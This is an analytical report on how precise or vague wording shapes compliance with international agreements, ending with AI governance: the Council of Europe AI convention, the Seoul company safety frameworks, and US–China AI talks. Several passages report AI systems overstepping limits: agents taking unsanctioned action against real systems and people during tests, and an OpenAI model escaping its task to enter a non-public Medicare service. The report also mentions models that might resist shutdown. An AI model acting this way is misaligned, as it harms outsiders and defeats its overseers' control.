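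Governments still disagree over whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm. In 1996, the International Court of Justice unanimously advised the UN General Assembly that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, but this opinion was not binding. Christopher Ford, a US diplomat, argued in 2007 that the treaty requires only a good-faith attempt, and the drafting history gives this reading some support.

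In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Court dismissed those three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split 8–8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

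The parties have also tried to settle the meaning themselves at the conferences they hold every five years. In 2000 the nuclear powers gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and all the parties present agreed on 13 practical steps. Such a unanimous statement can arguably count as a later agreement about meaning. But within a few years the Bush administration had stopped supporting several of the steps, including ratification of the test-ban treaty. The 2015 and 2022 conferences produced no agreed final document.

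The non-nuclear states had their best chance to demand more in 1995, when they could still refuse to extend the treaty indefinitely. They agreed to the extension alongside a package of promises:

- to finish negotiating a test-ban treaty by 1996;
- to begin talks at once on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons;
- to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.

Negotiators finished the test-ban text on time, although the treaty has still not entered into force. The talks on nuclear material have never properly begun. The promise with a date did best, but negotiators had already been working on the test ban since 1994.

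World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did give non-nuclear states a legal basis for raising disarmament at every conference, and supporters of the 2017 ban treaty relied on it. But the NPT's inspection duty, which had a deadline and an agency to carry it out, produced a working system within about two years.

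### Firm words and flexible words

The selection problem also affects comparisons of vague and precise wording, because negotiators tend to use vague words where they disagree. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) examines a random sample of international agreements and finds that those on human rights are more often imprecise than the rest and contain more reservations.

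Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding text from 1991 on how to design a national human rights institution, such as a commission or an ombudsman. Some of its terms are firm and others are flexible. For example, an institution's mandate "shall" be in a constitution or a law, but the institution "may" have the power to hear individual complaints. Governments had almost no opportunity to water down the draft, so the flexible terms are not simply the ones they found controversial.

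Linos and Pegram recorded 22 institutional safeguards across 107 countries and added case studies. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states either ignored the flexible terms or reduced their efforts on them. The data suggest that wording a task flexibly may achieve no more than leaving it out. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they add that it would be surprising for particular phrases in a nonbinding text to have any effect.

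A likely explanation is that governments with limited money and goodwill use them to meet the duties that critics can easily check. Suppose an AI treaty requires each state to set up a national authority but says only that states should fund safety research "as appropriate". A reluctant government might pay for the authority out of its existing safety research budget. Safety research would then have less funding than before the treaty, despite the flexible duty to support it.

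These results may not carry over fully to AI. Anyone can check whether a law gives an institution a mandate, and a committee of fellow institutions grades each institution against the Principles. An AI treaty would require actions that are more burdensome and harder to observe. The study also cannot measure how many states firm wording would keep from joining a treaty, since no state had to sign the Principles.

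In Bernauer and colleagues' comparison of environmental agreements, those with numerical targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications, which gives a rough idea of how many members firm wording might lose. If an AI treaty would attract 100 states with flexible wording but only 70 with firm wording, and 40 percent of members would carry out the flexible duty but 80 percent the firm one, then firm wording would lead 56 states to act instead of 40. Flexible wording would lead more states to act if its compliance rate were more than 70 percent of the firm version's. Firm wording would also be a poor choice if the 30 missing states included those with the largest AI developers.

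### When the water runs short

In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), Fischhendler notes that ambiguity helps negotiators conclude talks on natural resources, and asks when it starts to do harm as states manage the resource together. The case study is the water agreement in the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, which Fischhendler also examines in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008).

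One clause of the 1994 treaty commits Israel and Jordan to "cooperate in finding sources" for an additional 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year for Jordan. It leaves open where the water will come from and who will pay. A joint committee, with three members from each side, had one year to produce a plan. The wording suited both governments at the time because Jordan could announce more water while Israel could deny that it had promised to give up its own.

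The year passed without a workable plan, and Jordan pressed Israel to supply the water. In 1997 Israel agreed to deliver about half the amount for the time being. The treaty also has no rule for sharing water in a drought. When a drought came in 1999, Israel wanted to cut its deliveries and Jordan insisted on the full amount, so the two governments had to settle the matter politically during the shortage.

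A vague clause does little damage while the parties can act on both readings at once. It becomes dangerous when events force them to choose one reading and the choice seriously harms the losing side. An AI treaty that required states to report "serious incidents" promptly would carry this risk. The parties could use different definitions for years, but they would discover the difference after an accident, when a government might have the most to hide and its neighbours would most need the information.

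The water agreement survived the 1999 dispute, and Israel has since sold Jordan more water than the original deal provided. A stricter drought rule might have prevented the dispute, or it might have stopped the two countries from reaching an agreement.

### A precise list can be worse than a vague principle

The 1992 climate convention combines a very vague principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", with exact groups of countries. Annex I lists 35 industrialised countries and the European Community, all of which accepted stronger duties on emissions. Annex II lists the richer ones among them, which must also help pay for action in developing countries. Countries in neither annex have lighter duties.

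Negotiators knew that the lists might become outdated, but they deferred the problem to a review due by the end of 1998. Even then, the parties could move a country only with its approval. Since 1992, the only countries added to Annex I have been European ones that agreed to join, such as Croatia, Malta and Cyprus. Mexico and South Korea stayed off the list even after they joined the OECD in the 1990s, and Singapore and Qatar have stayed off it too. Annex I countries produced roughly two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and now produce about a third. China, which is not in Annex I, became the largest emitter in about 2006.

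The groups shaped each later negotiation. In 1995 the parties decided that the next agreement would add no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. Two years later the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any such agreement unless developing countries also accepted emissions limits over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol limited only industrialised countries' emissions, and the United States never ratified it. Domestic industry might have blocked ratification anyway, but the division between the groups gave the protocol's opponents a strong argument.

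The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not use the annexes. It kept the vague principle but added that states should apply it "in the light of different national circumstances". It also required every country to prepare a pledge. On the last day, the United States found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide emission targets. It insisted on "should", because a binding duty might have required the Senate's consent, and the secretariat corrected the word as a drafting error.

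Finance has changed less. In 2024 the parties set a goal of 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", while contributions from countries such as China remained voluntary. More than 30 years after the convention, the original groups still largely determine who is expected to pay.

In this case the vague principle adapted, while the precise list protected the countries that benefited from staying off it. The rule for changing the list caused more of the trouble than its precision did. An AI treaty that named today's leading AI states could have the same problem within a few years, especially if each state could veto its own reclassification. A formula based on, for example, each country's share of the world's computing capacity would be just as firm and would reclassify countries automatically.

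### The first binding AI treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty is meant to make activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It includes duties to assess and reduce risks, though it is not a treaty about catastrophic risk. Its text describes it as a framework that later instruments may supplement.

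How much it requires depends on who is using the AI and why:

| Situation | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| A ministry uses AI to screen benefit claims | The state must apply the convention |
| A contractor runs the same system for the ministry | The state must apply the convention |
| A bank uses AI to turn down loans | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| An intelligence service uses AI for surveillance | The state need not apply the convention, but other international law still applies |
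| An army uses AI to select targets | National defence is outside the convention |
| A company tests a model that nobody can use yet | Outside the convention, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The last row matters most for AI safety because several dangerous capabilities first appear in testing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Under the ordinary meaning of the exception, the convention covers tests that could harm outsiders' rights, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A government could reply that the developer had designed the tests to prevent such harm. Even if the convention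 covered the tests, the state could choose how to address the risks created by a private company.

### Three answers on private companies

That choice was the hardest issue in the negotiations. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which is based partly on interviews with participants, reports that the EU wanted the duties to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept only a treaty that excluded companies by default, with a right to opt in. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy.

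The compromise requires each state to address the risks that companies create and to declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will do so. A state can apply the convention's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. The official commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) explanatory report, adds that acknowledging the risks is not enough. But a state need not pass a new law, and voluntary measures can count.

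By late October 2026, three of the signatories had made declarations about companies. The texts are in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database:

- Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies.
- The EU will also apply them, through its AI Act.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not describe.

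The Ukrainian declaration mostly repeats the words of the treaty, so other governments learn which option Ukraine chose but not what it will do. The EU's declaration is much more informative because it relies on the AI Act, which contains specific duties and fines. However, the EU can amend that law by itself, and so change what its international promise means. About ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention, its postponement of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems took effect. The delay broke no treaty duty because the convention was not yet in force, but domestic law will make up for the treaty's vague wording only as long as legislators keep that law in place.

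Critics think the choice leaves too much open. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the lack of clarity makes the law less predictable and could jeopardise the convention's aim, particularly because companies develop and deploy so much AI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out would "send a dangerous signal", as Hoxtell reports. Hoxtell also describes companies as excluded. That is somewhat too strong, because a state that did nothing about the risks from companies' AI would break the convention, though one that relied on a weak voluntary code probably would not.

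### Security and the ordinary duties

The two sides switched roles on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had not given the European Commission a mandate to include it, and they had insisted on a national security exemption in the AI Act. The final text does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, with the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

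This exemption is narrower than the one for defence. According to the Council of Europe report, the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, as well as the non-security uses of a system that also serves a security purpose. But the convention does not define national security. A government tempted to abuse the exemption will usually be the first to interpret it, and the convention does not name anyone who can reject that government's claim that an activity falls under national security.

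Much of the remaining text requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures. The report confirms that laws that predate the treaty can be enough, and that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. A state with good laws might therefore comply without changing anything. The treaty would then have no depth for that state, although it might make later backsliding harder.

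Elsewhere, countries may have little existing law to maintain. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. Not all of these jurisdictions have signed the convention, but the results suggest that parties will more often have to "adopt" new measures than "maintain" existing ones.

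Some duties are also much firmer than others. Each state "shall establish or designate" a body to oversee compliance, and must give it independence, powers, expertise and resources. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority. But states must only "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether to ban certain uses, but only those they themselves judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If Linos and Pegram's results apply here, reluctant governments will set up the oversight bodies and do little about the rest. An independent, well-funded body could then press them to do more.

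### Who will decide what the convention means?

The convention gives no court the power to settle disputes between the parties, who must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. Even the explanatory report opens by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation, though Article 32 of the Vienna Convention would probably let lawyers use it as evidence of the drafters' intent.

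The European Court of Human Rights may clarify some of the convention's vague wording. Hoxtell expects it to draw on the convention when applying existing human rights law to AI, and national judges could do the same. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly stresses that lawyers need to understand the treaty in the context of the organisation that produced it. But the Court has no jurisdiction over signatories outside Europe, such as the United States, Japan and Canada, so the treaty could acquire a detailed meaning in Europe while remaining vague elsewhere.

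The conference of the parties, the main follow-up body, can recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations will not be binding, but the parties should take them into account in good faith. If every party supported a recommendation, it could also count as a later agreement on the text's meaning under Article 31. Tightening the convention this way would be much easier than amending it, which requires the Council's Committee of Ministers to approve the change and then every party to accept it.

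The treaty leaves most of the conference's design for later. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, but there is no default if it fails. It has no fixed schedule of meetings. Each party must report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", in a format that the conference has yet to choose. Hoxtell points out that the states that ratify early will have a large say in these rules. With only a handful of members, they could agree to require detailed public reports before more reluctant states join, though this might discourage those states from joining.

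### HUDERIA, a method without a duty

The Council of Europe also offers governments and companies HUDERIA, a voluntary four-part method for assessing an AI system's effects. It developed the method with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and published it in November 2024. Users first study the system and its setting to see where it could affect people's rights. They consult the people it could affect, then judge how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is. Finally, they write a plan to prevent or reduce the harms, and they repeat the assessment as the system changes.

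For a hospital that uses AI to rank patients for surgery, this might mean checking whether the ranking disadvantages disabled patients, asking patient groups about it, and letting doctors overrule it. The convention alone would leave the country's government to work out what "assessment" and "mitigation" should involve.

Any state can use HUDERIA, even without signing the treaty. Hoxtell reports that a training event in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. Hoxtell thinks the method could make national practice more consistent, but warns that its flexibility could have the opposite effect and that funding for further training is uncertain.

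A government that ignores HUDERIA breaks no rule, but the method could still have influence. The Paris Principles were not binding either, and they influenced institutions in many countries through firm terms and a committee that graded the results. HUDERIA would have a better chance of similar influence if the conference asked each party to report whether it uses the method and, if not, what it uses instead. If enough governments came to treat the method as required by the convention, their practice could eventually help define the duty to assess risks.

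### Did flexible wording bring in more states?

The argument for the flexible text is that it attracted governments that would have refused a stricter one. EU governments could accept the compromise because the AI Act already bound their companies. Hoxtell reports that many of them, and the Commission, preferred wide membership to an ambitious text with few members. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, argued that the treaty had to be "binding yet flexible" so that countries with different legal systems could adapt it.

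This worked fairly well for getting signatures. The Dutch database lists 21 signatories: 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. All four governments that had pressed for flexibility on companies signed. But six of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed. Schwab and colleagues note that no state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. China was also absent.

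Ratification has gone much worse. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count towards those three, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Even if enough governments ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

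The flexible wording weakened the treaty but secured the signatures of the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, which had asked for it. None of them has yet made a binding commitment. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. The others may still commit themselves, and a stricter treaty might have lost them for good. The EU and Norway have chosen to apply the duties to companies despite the flexible wording.

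The timetable alone is no reason to dismiss the convention. The Council's 2001 cybercrime convention has the same ratification threshold and took about 31 months to enter into force. The AI convention would match that pace if it took effect in April 2027. The cybercrime convention now has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan, and Hoxtell cites it as a model of durable, flexible drafting.

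The comparison also gives the critics an argument, because the cybercrime convention's core duties are much firmer. States can enter reservations and choose some of their methods, but they must criminalise specific acts, such as illegal access to computers, and keep a contact point available around the clock to help other parties with investigations. States outside Europe accepted these duties partly to get that help in return. The AI convention offers its members reports, shared information and a seat at a conference, so a government that stays out gives up much less.

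## Have governments and companies filled in the AI safety pledges they left open?

Governments and companies have done fairly well at delivering reports, meetings and company policies, but they have not produced shared limits. They made most of their international AI safety promises in summit statements and fact sheets rather than treaties. These documents are non-binding and need no ratification, which should make the missing details easier to settle, since nobody has to wait for a parliament and a government can withdraw if it changes its mind.

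### The thresholds promised in Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", a phrase that lets each country write its own.

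At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further. Their statement described AI capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or evading human oversight. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement.

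This was a weak form of deferral. The ministers stated only an ambition to develop proposals for other governments to consider. They named nobody to write the proposals and set no consequence for failing to produce them.

Some preparatory work followed. The OECD consulted experts on risk thresholds that summer, and in November Britain's AI Safety Institute helped run a conference on companies' safety frameworks. But governments brought no joint proposal to Paris. About 60 countries signed a statement there that contains no thresholds and covers companies' earlier pledges in half a sentence, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The United States and Britain refused to sign, Britain partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. J.D. Vance, the new US vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

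The New Delhi summit of February 2026 attracted more signatures, with more than 80 countries endorsing its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration focuses on skills, economic growth and access to AI, much as the UN's Dialogue did that July, and it contains no thresholds either. The host countries had also renamed the event, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit and then AI Impact Summit.

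| Promise | Made at | Due | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific report on AI risks | Bletchley | First version by Seoul | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Cooperation among national AI safety institutes | Seoul | No date | A network from November 2024, which has run joint tests |
| Proposals for shared thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | Before Paris | No joint proposal in Paris or New Delhi |
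| Published safety frameworks from companies | Seoul | Paris | 12 of 20 companies by March 2025 |

The scientific report was much easier to ask for than the thresholds, since no government had to restrain a company in order to publish it. Its design may also have helped. It had a named chair, Yoshua Bengio, a staff paid for by the British government, and a deadline, while the thresholds had only a deadline. A named drafting group might have produced a paper on thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Trump administration would probably have rejected it.

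### Twenty companies and twelve frameworks

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company could reduce them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

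In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 such frameworks, all from signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The deadline clearly had some effect, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

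In December 2025, METR still counted 12 signatories with frameworks. The eight without one included Mistral in France and Zhipu and MiniMax in China, which all release powerful models that anyone can download. Others matter less, such as Inflection, which had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft when it signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so the share of signatories with frameworks overstates coverage.

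Whether the 12 frameworks contain the promised thresholds depends on how strictly one reads them. METR lists dangerous-capability thresholds, and conditions for halting deployment or development, among the elements the policies commonly share. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, were much harsher. In December 2025 they scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. They found that companies generally do not quantify how much risk they will tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

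Both assessments can be right, because most of the thresholds are verbal descriptions that the company itself interprets. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, for example, development stops only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. On a literal reading, a second model with the same dangerous ability might not meet this threshold, because the first would already enable the scenario.

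A numerical threshold can be precise and still be lenient. xAI's final framework, from August 2025, is unusually precise. It allows the company's models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information on subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can check the second threshold, but a model that lies 45 percent of the time would meet it.

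The frameworks have still changed what some companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its framework required stronger protection in that case, so the company tightened security around the model and added filters against requests for help with such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with an agent two months later. Both companies released their products with these protections in place.

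No government or tribunal decides whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by not publishing adequate safety information when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, and the dispute went no further.

### Which revisions made the frameworks stronger?

A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. This is useful in a field that changes quickly, but it also lets the company remove a duty once it becomes expensive.

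| Framework | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | Replaces a draft and adds numerical limits | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Clearer criteria for which risks to track | Drops persuasion as a tracked risk, and allows looser safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them |
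| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Drops the promise to pause by itself if its safeguards fall behind |

Anthropic's change matters most because its old framework came closest to the halting condition that companies had promised in Seoul. The company argued that stopping while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer, and OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on similar reasoning. Both companies may be right, but shared government thresholds could have reduced this problem. Ministers did not set those thresholds, so each company set its own and then had to worry about competitors with laxer ones.

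Companies have sometimes slowed AI development without a written rule requiring it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced what ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) calls a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also scaling back its development. A firm halting rule doesn't guarantee a slowdown, since the company may rewrite it. But outsiders can't base plans on a voluntary slowdown, and Amodei warned at the time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

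Legislators have since made part of the Seoul pledge binding. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to something similar. Lawmakers could build on existing frameworks, which supports the case for starting with voluntary pledges. But California still lets each company choose its thresholds, so the state can fine a company for ignoring its framework but can do much less if the framework is weak.

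### Washington and Beijing start again

The United States and China had already tried an AI dialogue once. In November 2023, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Later in 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached at the time of writing.

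The Geneva talks suffered from unsettled details. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes. China also seemed to treat the dialogue as one way to stabilise relations in general, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The channel disappeared when the US government changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the American side had staffed it.

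In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of official AI talks, and a few days later China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to hold them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By then they had gone two years without such talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

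The first new talks took place in September, alongside trade consultations and just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the article, expected officials to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

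### One agreement in two versions

At the end of the visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, and published separate texts. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports the American version. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists AI seventh of the eight items.

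| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
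| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

The two texts have mostly small differences and match closely enough to suggest that officials agreed on the wording. An exception is the name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text published at almost the same time uses "AI" throughout.

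Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, though *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, which would make the difference only stylistic. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was ordinary AI and that the channel covers only more advanced systems. That argument would be weak, since the Chinese text plainly covers AI incidents, but the governments could have ruled it out with one shared definition.

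### Which incidents, and who picks up the phone?

Neither text defines an incident. The next day, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert.

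In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its task during an internal training and evaluation exercise and entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed patients' records. Suppose the system had belonged to China's health ministry. American officials might reasonably decide that an intrusion that harmed nobody was not serious, while Chinese officials who found it themselves might reasonably take it for espionage. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of mistake because the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond.

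The American government would also have to know about the intrusion before it could warn anyone, so a channel between governments can work only as fast as companies report to them. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, about three months after it happened. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and those reports go to a state agency.

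The Chinese side seems to have understood how much was missing. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The article lists three possible subjects:

- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control;
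- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report them;
- how to give China a full part in AI discussions and let more countries be heard.

The second item would turn the channel into something like a duty, with a deadline and a consequence. An account like this does not set Chinese policy, and the list may partly be meant to make China look like the more serious partner. Still, the list is more specific than anything in the two official texts.

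Bessent's list only partly overlapped with it. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to set up the direct channel for alerts. Exchanging practices is useful, but it doesn't commit either government to following them.

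### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI again differ, and the differences now go beyond a name.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. It attributes the point about AI to Xi, but says the two sides agreed on a separate action plan for the whole relationship.

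The American account is more ambitious. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the agreement in several ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched without a human.

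The first of these rules would give a person a part in every decision to fire, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave each target after that to machines. Even the strictest version does not define "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. On the night after Bessent's interview, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to weaken the mandate for talks on autonomous weapons.

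So far, the understanding is known only from one official's description. If China confirms it, the understanding would go further than the 2024 nuclear statement because it would also cover conventional operations.

Trump's own description was looser. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on super intelligence, but that the leaders had not discussed what these would be.

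The session promised for November may not have happened. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, and neither appears to have reported holding it by 5 December. Even this is hard to judge because both texts promise an "exchange" without saying who must take part or for how long. Bessent had also said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments could count an hour between the presidents, mostly on other subjects, as the promised exchange. That conversation did not publicly settle the questions about incidents and alerts.

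### Does a channel lead to limits or take their place?

Supporters of small steps think the United States and China are too suspicious of each other to start with anything bigger. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow work on clearly shared risks, including communication about incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September summit for its working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

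The usual precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. They signed a partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. The hotline probably didn't cause the ban, since the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to want each agreement, but it didn't prevent the ban either. The superpowers also left open which accidents required a warning, and eight years passed without a disaster before they agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

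The hotline was specified in much more detail than the AI channel, though. Its founding agreement set out the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end. But a channel helps only if somebody has instructions to answer it. China and the United States agreed on a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008, yet China's defence minister declined to take the American secretary's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

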